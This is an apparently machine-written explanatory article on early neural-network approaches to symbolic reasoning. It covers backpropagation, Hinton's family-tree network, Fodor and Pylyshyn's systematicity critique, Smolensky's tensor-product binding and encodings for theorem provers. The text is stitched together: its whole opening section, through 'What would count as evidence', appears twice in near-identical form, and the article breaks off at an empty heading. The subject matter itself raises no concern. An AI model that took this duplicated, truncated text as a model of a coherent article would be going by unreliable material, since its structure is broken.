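# Teaching neural networks symbolic reasoning: the early methods and what large language models took from them

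## Symbols, inference and the first networks that learned relations

Symbolic inference derives new expressions from given ones by rules that depend only on the form of those expressions. Logic and school algebra both work this way. For decades, programmers wrote the rules by hand and computers applied them. In the mid-1980s, some researchers began to train neural networks to do it instead. These are programs built from many simple numerical units joined by adjustable connections, and training changed the connections until the network reproduced a set of correct inferences. The tasks grew harder over the years, from completing facts about a family to judging whether one statement follows from another, integrating functions and guiding theorem provers (programs that search for a formal proof of a stated theorem). Today's large language models are also neural networks, and several of the methods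 they rely on have precedents in these earlier, much smaller systems.

Nobody writes rules of inference into a network that learns relations, so people have argued from the start about whether it infers anything. Answering that question requires a clear idea of what a rule does.

### Inference by form

Here is a short derivation, with the rule that licenses each line in brackets.

1. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris. (Given.)
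2. Turtles are slower than rabbits. (From 1: "P and Q" yields P.)
3. Rabbits are slower than Ferraris. (From 1: "P and Q" yields Q.)
4. Turtles are slower than Ferraris. (From 2 and 3: "x is slower than y" and "y is slower than z" yield "x is slower than z".)

The turtles and the Ferraris come from *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 attack on neural networks as models of the mind. No step requires any knowledge of turtles, and every line still follows if "glaciers" replaces "turtles". The size of the pieces doesn't matter either, since the rule that yields P from "P and Q" also works when P is a long formula. But the last step does require "slower than" to mean the same in line 2 as in line 3. If its meaning changed slightly between them, nothing would guarantee line 4.

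### How a network learns from examples

A network has no lines and no rules, only numbers. Each unit has an activity between 0 and 1. To compute it, unit j adds up the activities of the units that feed it, each multiplied by the weight on the connection, and squeezes the total into range:

xⱼ = Σᵢ yᵢ wⱼᵢ  and  yⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−xⱼ))

The units are arranged in layers. An input sets the activities of the bottom layer, the network then computes the activities of each higher layer in order, and the activities of the top layer are the answer. Everything the network can do therefore depends on its weights, and training is a search for good ones.

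Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described the search procedure that most later work adopted. (They noted that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had found variants of it independently.) The procedure starts from a measure of error over the training examples, half the sum of squared differences between the activity y of each output unit and the activity d that it ought to have:

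E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

Backpropagation computes how a small change in each weight would change E, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers E. If an output unit has activity 0.5 and the right answer is 1, the difference is −0.5. The squeezing function has slope y(1 − y), here 0.25, so E changes with the unit's total input at a rate of −0.5 × 0.25 = −0.125. If the unit below has activity 0.8, the rate for the weight between them is −0.125 × 0.8 = −0.1, and with a step size of 0.01 the weight rises by 0.001.

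The training examples don't specify correct outputs for the hidden units, which are the units in the middle layers. The procedure calculates each hidden unit's rate by multiplying the rates already found for the units above by their connecting weights and adding the results. It then repeats the calculation one layer down. The backward pass takes about as much computing as the forward pass. Training begins with small random weights because two units that started out identical would stay identical.

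Hidden units matter because some regularities can't be detected from any single input. The same paper demonstrated this with a network that judged whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle, a task in which one input alone gives no evidence either way. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible rows, the network solved the problem with two hidden units. Each unit's weights were equal and opposite across the middle and in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 on each side, so its weighted inputs summed to zero only when the row was symmetrical.

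The solution is elegant, but Rumelhart and colleagues trained the network on every possible row, so they had none left to test it on. A network with enough weights can store its examples one by one, as a table would. The usual check is to hold some examples out of training and then test the network on them.

### The family trees

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, applied this check to a small invented world of two families, one English and one Italian. Each has twelve people, and the two family trees have the same shape. Christopher and Penelope have the same positions in the English tree as Roberto and Maria in the Italian one, and the English grandchildren, Colin and Charlotte, match the Italian Alfonso and Sophia. Every fact takes the form (person 1, relationship, person 2), as in (Colin, has-aunt, Jennifer). There are twelve relationships: father, mother,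 husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece.

The network had to supply person 2, given the other two terms. Hinton counted 104 such questions that have an answer. Later papers sometimes give 112 for the same trees, because Colin, Charlotte and their two Italian counterparts each have two uncles and two aunts, and these papers count each of those answers separately.

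The network has 24 input units for person 1, one per individual, and 12 for the relationship. To ask for Colin's aunts, Hinton switched on only the Colin unit and the has-aunt unit. The person units feed a group of 6 hidden units, and the relationship units feed a separate group of 6. Both groups feed a central layer of 12, which feeds a layer of 6, which feeds 24 output units, one per person. Colin has two aunts, so two output units should come on.

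The input has one unit per person, which is a deliberately uninformative code. It makes every pair of people equally similar, and nothing about Colin's unit shows that he is young, English or male. But all 24 people have to pass through 6 units, so training must find a pattern of activity over those 6 for each person, and patterns that reflect what people have in common make the facts easier to store.

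Hinton calls the inferences that such patterns make possible *micro-inferences*. For example, a hidden unit might come on whenever person 1 is old and the relationship joins people of the same age, as has-husband does in these conventional families. That unit can then switch on the feature "old" for person 2. This narrows the choice of husband, and other units working on other features can narrow it further. The same unit applies to many facts, including new ones. If training has led the network to represent a new person, Jane, as old, its answer when asked for her husband will lean towards someone old.

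A micro-inference is much weaker than a rule in the turtle derivation. A rule produces its conclusion outright, whereas a micro-inference pushes some features of the answer up or down, and the sum of these pushes determines the answer. Hinton compared the search for useful features to the way chemists had to arrive at categories like "acid" and "salt" before they could state laws. He conceded, however, that scientists would not normally be content with a theory made of a huge number of statistical "laws" that required heavy computation to work out its predictions.

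Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 questions for 1,500 sweeps and held out the other 4. By the end it answered all the training questions correctly, with every right output above 0.8 and every wrong one below 0.2. He ran the experiment twice from different random weights and counted an answer to a held-out question as correct if the right output unit was above 0.5 and all the others were below. One run got all four right and the other got three. The paper in *Nature* by Rumelhart and colleagues, which uses the same network, reports only that it generalized correctly to the four.

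Inspecting the trained weights showed that one of the 6 units that encode person 1 mainly separates the English from the Italians. Most of the others do not encode nationality, so each English person has nearly the same code as the Italian counterpart. Another unit encodes generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encodes which branch of the family a person belongs to. None of these properties is given in the inputs or outputs. No unit encodes the sex of person 1. Hinton's explanation is that the network did not need it, because each of the twelve relationship words already determines the sex of person 2, and one of the 6 relationship units does nothing but predict that. The network would have needed the sex of person 1 if the relationships had included a word like "spouse".

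Luck cannot explain seven right answers out of eight when there were 24 people to choose from, and neither can simple association. In each held-out question, person 1 had never occurred with the correct answer during training but had occurred with other answers, so any method that relied on direct correlations between input and output would have favoured a wrong answer. But eight trials are very few, and the network had seen 96 per cent of the facts in its world. Unless the four held-out questions happened to include the same question about both families, it had also seen the equivalent fact about the other family. The outputs show a trace of this, because on every held-out question the network had a slight tendency to activate the equivalent person in the wrong tree. A larger gap, which Hinton acknowledged, was that he knew of no general theory of how a set of examples should be used to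 reach conclusions about new cases, so he could only show that the procedure gave sensible results in particular domains.

Paccanaro and Hinton report in *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding* that the 1986 system had trouble generalizing when many facts were missing from the training set. Their replacement has more built-in structure. It learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each person and a matrix for each relationship, and trains them so that multiplying the matrix for "aunt" by the vector for Colin gives a result close to the vector for one of his aunts. With 28 of the 112 facts left out of training, this method could generally complete all 112. On a second task, simple additions and subtractions on whole numbers, it learned from 143 facts and then completed all 430. Its drawback is that it assumes, before any training, that every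 relationship works like a matrix multiplication.

### The objection from systematicity

In the 1980s, the programme of modelling the mind with networks was called connectionism, and it was fashionable. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought its popularity rested on a confusion, which they explained with two toy machines. The first has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on it, the machine writes P. The second is a network in which exciting a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". Both machines get from "A and B" to "A". The tape machine relies on the expression "A and B" containing "A", so the same mechanism works for "C and D" and every other conjunction. The network's "A and B" node has no parts, and its label is only there for people reading the diagram, so swapping the labels would not change how the network runs.

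They argued that the network therefore lacks *systematicity*. A speaker's ability to understand some sentences is tied to the ability to understand certain others. No native speaker of English can say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English by memorizing an enormous phrase book could easily have such gaps, since it is possible to learn any page without the rest. They held that thought is systematic too, so whoever can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They explained this by saying that the two thoughts are made of the same parts.

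Inference has the same property. People who can conclude that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store", and also from a version with four names, can conclude it from a version with three. A network might not. Its node for "P and Q and R" has no structural relation to its node for "P and Q", so it could make one inference and not the other. They wrote that nothing in the architecture rules out a mind that simplifies only an arbitrary subset of such premises.

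Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be made systematic. Its designer could include a node for "a stands in relation R to b" only where there is also a node for "b stands in relation R to a". They objected that this merely stipulates systematicity. Since all minds are systematic, they argued, a theory of mind has to supply a mechanism that makes them so, and the only one they knew of was a system of symbols with parts. They also granted that a network can implement such a system, as a computer's circuits do, but then the symbols would provide the psychological theory and the network would only describe how they are implemented.

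Hinton's family network shows what they had in mind. It represents Colin with one unit when he is person 1, at the input, and a different unit when he is person 2, at the output, and no connection marks the two as the same boy. Training the network on who Colin's aunts are does not guarantee the right answer about who Jennifer's nephew is, which it has to learn from separate examples. Hinton deliberately chose codes tied to a role. He argued that a network that retrieves whole facts from fragments needs a cue that means "John as agent", and that a single all-purpose code for John makes a poor one. He also knew that something has to recognize John across roles, and pointed to an earlier design of his with one master code per concept and a mechanism for translating between codes. He left that design out of the family network.

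Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that if this kind of code treats "John-agent" and "John-patient" as primitive features, the two are no more closely related than either is to "has-a-handle". Such features also become ambiguous when they represent two facts at once. The set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient} could mean either that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally or that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. Adding finer features, such as being the agent of a loving of Mary, removes the ambiguity, but the number of features needed then approaches the number of sentences in the language.

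### Structure in vectors

The most developed reply to this attack came from the computer scientist Paul Smolensky. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gave a method for representing a structure with parts as a pattern of activity. The method treats a structure as a set of roles and the things that fill them. In the string "aba", for example, the roles are the three positions and the fillers are the letters "a", "b" and "a". Each role and each filler has its own vector. The method binds a filler to a role by multiplying each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector, an operation called the tensor product. The sum of these bindings represents the whole structure.

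For example, let John be (1, 2), Mary (3, 1), the agent role (1, 1) and the patient role (1, −1). The example leaves out the verb because it would need its own role and longer role vectors.

| Pattern | Activity of the four units |
|---|---|
| John as agent | 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| Mary as patient | 3, −3, 1, −1 |
| Sum: John loves Mary | 4, −2, 3, 1 |
| Mary as agent | 3, 3, 1, 1 |
| John as patient | 1, −1, 2, −2 |
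| Sum: Mary loves John | 4, 2, 3, −1 |

The two sums differ, and no single unit stands for John or for the agent role, but the parts can be recovered. The agent in "John loves Mary" can be found by splitting the pattern into (4, −2) and (3, 1), multiplying each pair by the agent vector, adding within the pair and halving. The result is (1, 2), the vector for John. The same steps with the patient vector give (3, 1), the vector for Mary. Recovery is exact as long as the role vectors are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many units as there are roles. If a network has to hold more than it has room for, accuracy declines gradually.

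This answers one part of the objection. "John as agent" and "John as patient" are no longer unrelated primitives, because both are built from the same vector for John, and a network that can build one of the two sentences this way has everything it needs to build the other. The method also avoids the separate pool of units for each slot that the family network and most others of the time used to represent structure.

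Smolensky wrote that a symbolic program rebuilt out of units might be faster and survive hardware faults but would be as brittle as the original, so he did not want to build one. He expected a network to operate on the whole pattern at once, under many soft constraints, and thought that symbolic rules could only approximate the result. Similarly, *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) took the numbers in a network to stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use.

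Defenders of symbols replied that the pattern 4, −2, 3, 1 does not contain John's vector the way a written sentence contains the word "John", because the vector has to be calculated. Fodor and Pylyshyn had required that the parts of a representation be physically present and that they cause what the system does next. By that standard, the tensor product either has no real parts or, if the network extracts John's vector and then applies a rule to it, is one more way of implementing symbols. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, describes the core of attempts like Smolensky's as the claim that networks can have a syntax, and processes sensitive to it, in a non-classical way. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, uses the tensor product to rebut the charge that networks can be systematic only by implementing a classical architecture. Much of the disagreement is about whether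 something that can be recovered exactly, but is not separately present, counts as a part.

Smolensky's recipe has another gap, which matters more to anyone who wants to train a network. The recipe is a design, and it doesn't show that backpropagation would learn such a code from examples. Smolensky doubted that the learning procedures of the day were strong enough to find representations of language by themselves.

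### What would count as evidence

Fodor and Pylyshyn would not have accepted good scores on unseen sentences as enough. They asked for a mechanism that makes gaps impossible, or at least abnormal, and that is not a symbol system under another description. Their argument assumes that minds have no such gaps, which could turn out to be false. They called this an empirical question for animals, but were ready to bet that animals do not often have such gaps. An animal would have one if it could learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but not the picture in which the triangle is larger than the square. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed for exceptions, such as an animal's response to the shape of a predator.

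Smolensky's position requires a detailed account of how patterns of activity carry structure, and working models that use it. Behaviour that follows symbolic rules only approximately would support his position. He wrote that even if a future network learned to represent sentences, someone would still have to explain how it did so, and that simply observing much simpler networks had already proved "woefully inadequate" for that purpose.

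So each camp can cite the same successful network as support, and this has happened repeatedly. According to *On being systematically connectionist*, by 1994 designers and others had presented quite a few models as at least partly meeting the challenge, but it was generally unclear whether any of them did.

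## Symbols, inference and the first networks that learned relations

Symbolic inference is the derivation of new expressions from given ones by rules that depend only on the form of those expressions, as in logic and school algebra. For decades, computers did this with hand-written programs that applied rules stated by a programmer. In the mid-1980s some researchers began training neural networks to do it instead. A neural network is a program built from many simple numerical units joined by adjustable connections, and training changed those connections until the network reproduced a set of correct inferences. The tasks grew harder over the years, from completing facts about a family to judging whether one statement follows from another, integrating functions and guiding theorem provers (programs that search for formal proofs). Today's large language models are also neural networks, and several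 of the methods they rely on have precedents in these earlier, much smaller systems.

Nobody writes rules of inference into such a network, so people have argued from the start about whether it infers anything. Answering that question requires a clear idea of what a rule does.

### Inference by form

Here is a short derivation, with the rule that licenses each line in brackets.

1. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris. (Given.)
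2. Turtles are slower than rabbits. (From 1: "P and Q" yields P.)
3. Rabbits are slower than Ferraris. (From 1: "P and Q" yields Q.)
4. Turtles are slower than Ferraris. (From 2 and 3: "x is slower than y" and "y is slower than z" yield "x is slower than z".)

The example of the turtles and the Ferraris comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a 1988 attack on neural networks as models of the mind. No step requires any knowledge of turtles, and every line still follows if "glaciers" replaces "turtles". The size of the pieces doesn't matter either, since the rule that yields P from "P and Q" works just as well when P is itself a long formula. The last step does require "slower than" to mean the same in lines 2 and 3. If its meaning changed even slightly between them, line 4 might not follow.

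### How a network learns from examples

A network has no lines and no rules, only numbers. Each unit has an activity between 0 and 1. To compute it, unit j adds up the activities of the units that feed it, each multiplied by the weight on the connection, and squeezes the total into range:

xⱼ = Σᵢ yᵢ wⱼᵢ  and  yⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−xⱼ))

The units sit in layers. An input sets the activities of the bottom layer, each layer then determines the activities of the one above, and the activities of the top layer are the answer. What the network can do therefore depends on its weights, and training is a search for good ones.

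Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described a way to conduct that search, which they called backpropagation. (They noted that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had found variants of it independently.) The procedure starts from a measure of error over the training examples, half the sum of squared differences between the activity y of each output unit and the activity d that it ought to have:

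E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

Backpropagation computes how much E would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers E. Suppose an output unit has activity 0.5 where the right answer is 1, a difference of −0.5. At activity y, the squeezing function has slope y(1 − y), which is 0.25 here, so E changes with the unit's total input at a rate of −0.5 × 0.25 = −0.125. If the unit below has activity 0.8, the rate for the weight between them is −0.125 × 0.8 = −0.1, and with a step size of 0.01 the weight rises by 0.001.

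The training data don't specify correct values for hidden units, the units in the middle layers. To find the rate at which the error changes with a hidden unit's activity, the procedure multiplies the rate already worked out for each unit above by the connecting weight and adds up the results. It then repeats the calculation one layer down. The whole backward pass takes about as much computing as the forward pass. Training begins with small random weights because two units that started out identical would stay identical.

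Hidden units matter because some regularities can't be detected from any single input. The same paper demonstrated this with a network that learned to detect whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle, a task in which one input alone gives no evidence either way. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible rows, the network solved the problem with two hidden units. In each unit, the weights at mirrored positions were equal and opposite, and the three weights on each side were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so the weighted inputs summed to zero only when the row was symmetrical.

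The solution is elegant, but Rumelhart and colleagues trained the network on every possible row, so they had none left to test it on. A network with enough weights can store its examples one by one, as a table would. The usual way to check for this is to hold some examples out of training and then test the network on them.

### The family trees

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) applied this check to two invented families, one English and one Italian. Each has twelve people, and the two family trees have the same shape. Christopher and Penelope correspond to Roberto and Maria, and the English grandchildren, Colin and Charlotte, correspond to Alfonso and Sophia. Every fact takes the form (person 1, relationship, person 2), as in (Colin, has-aunt, Jennifer). There are twelve relationships: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother,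 sister, nephew and niece.

The network had to produce person 2, given the other two terms. The two trees allow 104 questions of this kind. The network has 24 input units for person 1, one per individual, and 12 for the relationship. To ask for Colin's aunts, Hinton switched on only the Colin unit and the has-aunt unit. The person units feed a group of 6 hidden units, and the relationship units feed a separate group of 6. Both groups feed a central layer of 12, which feeds another layer of 6, which feeds 24 output units, one per person. Colin has two aunts, so two output units should come on.

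The input code has one unit per person and is deliberately uninformative. It makes all pairs of people equally similar, and nothing about the Colin unit marks Colin as young, English or male. But the input for all 24 people passes through the same 6 units, so training must settle on a pattern of activity over those units for each person. The facts are easier to store if these patterns reflect what people have in common.

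Hinton called the inferences that such patterns make possible *micro-inferences*. For example, a hidden unit might come on whenever person 1 is old and the relationship joins people of the same age, as has-husband does in these conventional families. That unit can then switch on the feature "old" for person 2. This doesn't identify the husband, but it narrows the candidates, and units for other features can narrow them further. The same unit serves many facts and also applies to new ones. If the network has learned to represent a new person, Jane, as old, and is asked who her husband is, its answer will lean towards someone old.

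Micro-inferences are much weaker than the rules in the turtle derivation. A rule produces its conclusion outright, whereas a micro-inference pushes some features of the answer up or down, and the sum of these pushes determines the answer. Hinton compared the search for useful features to the way scientists had to arrive at categories like "acid" and "salt" before they could state laws, but conceded that scientists would not normally be content with a theory made of a huge number of statistical "laws" that needed heavy computation to yield predictions.

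Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 questions for 1,500 sweeps and held out the other 4. By the end it answered all the training questions correctly, with every right output above 0.8 and every wrong one below 0.2. This did not surprise Hinton, and it is not very surprising given that the network had 576 connections for only 100 questions. He ran the experiment twice, starting from different random weights, and counted an answer to a held-out question as correct if the right output unit was above 0.5 and all the others were below. The network got all four right in one run and three in the other. The *Nature* paper by Rumelhart and colleagues, which uses the same network, reports only that it generalized correctly to the four.

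After training, the weights showed that one of the 6 units that encode person 1 mainly separates the English from the Italians. Most of the others ignore nationality, so each English person has nearly the same code as their Italian counterpart. Another unit encodes generation, with the middle generation at an intermediate activity, and another encodes which branch of the family a person belongs to. None of these properties appears in the inputs or outputs. No unit encodes the sex of person 1. Hinton's explanation is that this information was not useful, because each of the twelve relationship words already fixes the sex of person 2. One of the 6 relationship units does nothing but predict that sex. The sex of person 1 would have been useful for a word like "spouse", because the sex of the spouse depends on it.

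Seven right answers in eight trials, with 24 people to choose from, is too many to be luck. Simple association does not explain the result either, because in each held-out question person 1 had never occurred with the correct answer during training and had occurred with other answers. A method that relied on direct correlations between input and output would therefore have favoured wrong answers. But eight trials are very few, and the network had seen 96 per cent of the facts in its world. Unless the four held-out questions included a matching pair, it had also seen the equivalent fact about the other family for each question. The outputs show a trace of this, since on every held-out question the network had a slight tendency to activate the equivalent person in the wrong tree. Hinton also acknowledged a larger gap, which was that he knew of no general theory of how to draw conclusions about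 new cases from a set of examples. He could therefore only show that the procedure gave sensible results in particular domains.

Paccanaro and Hinton report in *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding* that the 1986 system had trouble generalizing when many facts were missing from the training set. Their replacement learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each person and a matrix for each relationship, and trains them so that multiplying the matrix for "aunt" by the vector for Colin gives a result near the vector for one of his aunts. They counted 112 facts in the two family trees, because they listed each of a child's two uncles and two aunts separately, and the method could generally complete all 112 when 28 were left out of training. On simple additions and subtractions of whole numbers, it learned from 143 facts and then completed all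 430. However, the method assumes before any training that every relationship works like a matrix multiplication.

### The objection from systematicity

In the 1980s, connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with networks, was fashionable. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that much of the enthusiasm rested on confusion, and they illustrated this with two toy machines. The first has a tape and writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on it. The second is a network in which exciting a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". Both machines get from "A and B" to "A". On the tape, the expression "A and B" literally contains "A", and the machine's operation depends on that containment, so the same mechanism works for "C and D" and every other conjunction. The network's "A and B" node has no parts. Its label is there only for people reading the diagram, and swapping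 the labels would not change how the machine runs.

They argued that this deprives the network of *systematicity*, the way a speaker's ability to understand some sentences goes together with the ability to understand certain others. No native English speaker knows how to say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English by memorizing an enormous phrase book could easily have such gaps, since any page can be learned without the others. They held that thought is systematic too, so whoever can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They explained this by saying that the two thoughts share the same parts.

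Inference has the same property. People who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store", and from a version with four names, can also infer it from a version with three. A network might fail on the three-name version because its node for "P and Q and R" has no structural relation to its node for "P and Q", so it could make one inference without being able to make the other. They wrote that nothing in the architecture rules out a mind that simplifies only an arbitrary set of premises, such as those it acquired on a Tuesday.

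Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network can be systematic, since a designer could follow a policy of including a node for "a stands in relation R to b" only where there is also a node for "b stands in relation R to a". They objected that this only stipulates systematicity. They argued that because all minds are systematic, a theory of mind has to supply a mechanism that makes them so. The only one they knew of was a system of symbols with parts, which they called the Classical architecture. They also granted that a network can implement such a system, but then the psychological theory would be about the symbols, and the network would describe only how they are implemented.

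The family network shows what they meant. It represents Colin with one input unit when he is person 1 and a different output unit when he is person 2, and no connection marks the two as the same boy. Learning that Jennifer is one of Colin's aunts does not guarantee that the network will name Colin as Jennifer's nephew, which it has to learn from other examples. Hinton deliberately used a separate code for each role. He argued that a network that retrieves whole facts from fragments needs a cue that means "John as agent", and that a single all-purpose code for John makes a poor cue. He also recognized that something has to identify John across roles, and pointed to his earlier design with one master code per concept and a mechanism for translating between codes, but he left it out of the family network.

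Fodor and Pylyshyn specifically criticized this kind of code. They argued that if "John-agent" and "John-patient" are both primitive features, they are no more related to each other than either is to "has-a-handle". Such features are also ambiguous when they represent two facts at once. The set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient} fits the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, but it fits equally well the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. Adding finer features, such as being the agent of a loving of Mary, would remove the ambiguity, but the number of features would then approach the number of sentences in the language.

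### Structure in vectors

One of the most developed replies to this attack began with *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990), which gave a recipe for representing a structure with parts as a plain pattern of activity. The recipe treats a structure as a set of roles and the things that fill them. The string "aba", for example, has "a" in the first position, "b" in the second and "a" in the third. Each filler and each role gets a vector. Multiplying each number in a filler's vector by each number in a role's vector, an operation called the tensor product, binds the filler to the role. The sum of these bindings represents the whole structure.

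For example, let John be (1, 2), Mary (3, 1), the agent role (1, 1) and the patient role (1, −1). The verb is left out because it would need its own role and longer role vectors.

| Pattern | Activity of the four units |
|---|---|
| John as agent | 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| Mary as patient | 3, −3, 1, −1 |
| Sum: John loves Mary | 4, −2, 3, 1 |
| Mary as agent | 3, 3, 1, 1 |
| John as patient | 1, −1, 2, −2 |
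| Sum: Mary loves John | 4, 2, 3, −1 |

The two sums differ, and no single unit stands for John or for the agent role, but the parts can still be recovered. The pattern for "John loves Mary" splits into (4, −2) and (3, 1). Multiplying each pair by the agent vector element by element, adding within the pair and halving gives (1, 2), which is John. The same steps with the patient vector give (3, 1), which is Mary. Exact recovery is possible as long as the role vectors are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This requires each role vector to have at least as many components as there are roles. If a network has to hold more than it has room for, accuracy declines gradually.

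This answers one part of the objection. "John as agent" and "John as patient" are no longer unrelated primitives, because both come from the same vector for John, and a network that can build one of the two sentences this way has all it needs to build the other. The method also avoids the separate pool of units for each slot that the family network and most others of the time used to represent structure.

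Smolensky expected a network to operate on the whole pattern at once, under many soft constraints, and thought that symbolic rules could only approximate the result. He did not want to rebuild a symbolic program out of units because such a system, he wrote, might be faster and survive hardware faults but would be as brittle as the original. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) took the numbers in a network to stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use.

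Defenders of symbols objected that the pattern 4, −2, 3, 1 does not contain John's vector the way a written sentence contains the word "John"; the vector has to be calculated. Fodor and Pylyshyn had required that the parts of a representation be physically present and cause what the system does next. By that standard, the tensor product either has no real parts or, if the network extracts John's vector and then applies a rule to it, is another way of implementing symbols. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, identifies the core claim of approaches like the tensor product as being that networks can have a combinatorial syntax, and processes sensitive to it, in models that are not meant to be Classical. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, uses the tensor product to argue against the claim that networks can be systematic only by implementing a Classical architecture. Much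 of the disagreement is about whether something counts as a part if it can be recovered exactly by calculation but is not separately present.

A further gap matters more for anyone who wants to train a network. The tensor product is a designed code, and nothing in it shows that backpropagation would learn such a code from examples. Smolensky doubted that the learning procedures of the day were strong enough to find representations of language by themselves.

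### What would count as evidence

Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for a mechanism that enforces systematicity and is not a symbol system under another description. Good scores on unseen sentences would not be enough. Their argument assumes that a mind able to think one thought can also think closely related ones, which could turn out to be false. They called this an empirical question for animals, but were ready to bet that an animal able to learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can generally also learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger.

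Smolensky asked for a worked-out account of how patterns of activity carry structure, and for working models that use it. Behaviour that follows symbolic rules only approximately would fit his view well. He wrote that even if a future network learned to represent sentences, someone would still have to explain how it did so, and that observation alone had already proved inadequate for explaining networks with far simpler tasks.

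So both camps could draw opposite conclusions from the same successful network. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) reports that designers and others had offered quite a number of models as meeting the systematicity challenge at least in part, but that it was generally unclear whether they did. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) maintains that networks still lack anything like human systematicity. The strongest recent claim to the contrary comes from Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who trained a network by a method called meta-learning for compositionality and concluded that it matches human systematicity and perhaps explains it. Goodale and Mascarenhas call that conclusion premature in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026), because the model struggles to learn rules that differ even slightly from those in its training data. This is evidence against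 one model and one training method, and it leaves open whether others could do better.

Someone who wants a working reasoner and has no theory of mind to defend can ignore much of this. For them, a network that learns to implement a symbol system is a good result. The demand for no gaps still matters, because a program that derives P from "P and Q" but fails on "P and Q and R" is a poor reasoner whoever is right about minds. That demand led to tests of systematic generalization, which check whether a network applies a learned rule to every case the rule covers.

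## Choosing what the network predicts and how it reads a formula

Hinton's family network had a unit for every person and relationship, which works for 24 people. Logic and algebra have infinitely many formulas, so a network can't have a unit for each one. To train a network on them, researchers have to decide what it should output and how to turn a formula into numbers.

### Four things a network can predict

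The simplest output is a label. Given two formulas A and B, the network outputs the probability that A entails B, meaning that B is true in every case in which A is true. Training requires pairs of formulas with correct labels. In propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", an ordinary program can supply these by trying every combination of true and false for the variables, though n variables have 2ⁿ combinations. The network's output includes nothing that helps a reader check the label. Since a program already had to work out the training labels, networks of this kind are mostly useful as experiments on what a network can learn.

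A network can instead score candidates for a theorem prover to try. One use is premise selection, which means choosing known facts from a large library that are likely to help prove a new statement. According to *A Survey on Deep Learning for Theorem Proving* (2024), the first deep-learning systems for premise selection classified each fact as useful or not. The training examples come from existing proofs, and the facts a proof uses are the positive examples. The negative examples are less certain, since a fact that one proof didn't use might have been useful in another proof of the same statement. Mistakes in premise selection don't produce false theorems, because the prover still derives every step. However, useless facts slow the search, and leaving out a needed fact can prevent the prover from finding a proof.

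Goller (1999), in *Learning Search-Control Heuristics for Automated Deduction Systems with Folding Architecture Networks*, trained networks to score the intermediate states of a prover's search. States on the way to a proof were the good examples, and nearby states that led nowhere were the bad ones. Goller noticed that it makes little sense to judge each score separately, because a single low score on the way to a proof may keep the prover from ever reaching it, however well the other states score. Low scores along one whole path do no harm, though, if the prover finds a proof by another. Goller therefore rated each path by its lowest-scoring state, and the training error counted a failure only if no path to a proof rated higher than every path to a dead end.

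The network can also write out a complete answer, as Lample and Charton's did for integrals in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (2019). This requires many problems paired with their solutions and a sequence-to-sequence model, which is a network that reads one string of symbols and writes another. One wrong symbol usually makes the answer wrong. But some answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, you can check an integral by differentiating it.

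Finally, the network can predict the next proof step, which is one application of a rule or an earlier theorem. The training data are finished proofs or records of successful searches, split into pairs of a proof state and the step taken from it, so one long proof gives many examples. A prover rejects illegal steps at once, but it can waste time on legal steps that don't help. The network in *Property Invariant Embedding for Automated Reasoning* (Olšák, Kaliszyk and Urban, 2019) outputs both a probability for each step available to the prover and an estimate of the chance that the prover will succeed from its current state.

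### One formula in four encodings

Whatever the network predicts, it must receive the formula as numbers. The table shows how four common encodings represent the term f(a, g(b)) and a similar term in which the variable X occurs twice.

| Encoding | f(a, g(b)) | f(X, g(X)) |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol counts | a: 1, b: 1, f: 1, g: 1 | X: 2, f: 1, g: 1 |
| Tree | f above a and g; g above b | f above X and g; g above a second X |
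| Prefix sequence | f a g b | f X g X |
| Graph | edges f→a, f→g, g→b | a single variable node, with edges from f and from g |

As late as 2019, Olšák and colleagues wrote that most learned guidance for provers relied on hand-made features, which gave long vectors of mostly zeros. The simplest such features are symbol counts. They are quick to compute, but f(a, g(b)) and f(b, g(a)) have identical counts. Adding counts for pairs of neighbouring symbols separates these two terms, but any list of small fragments still gives some different formulas the same description.

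### Encoding a tree and training the encoder

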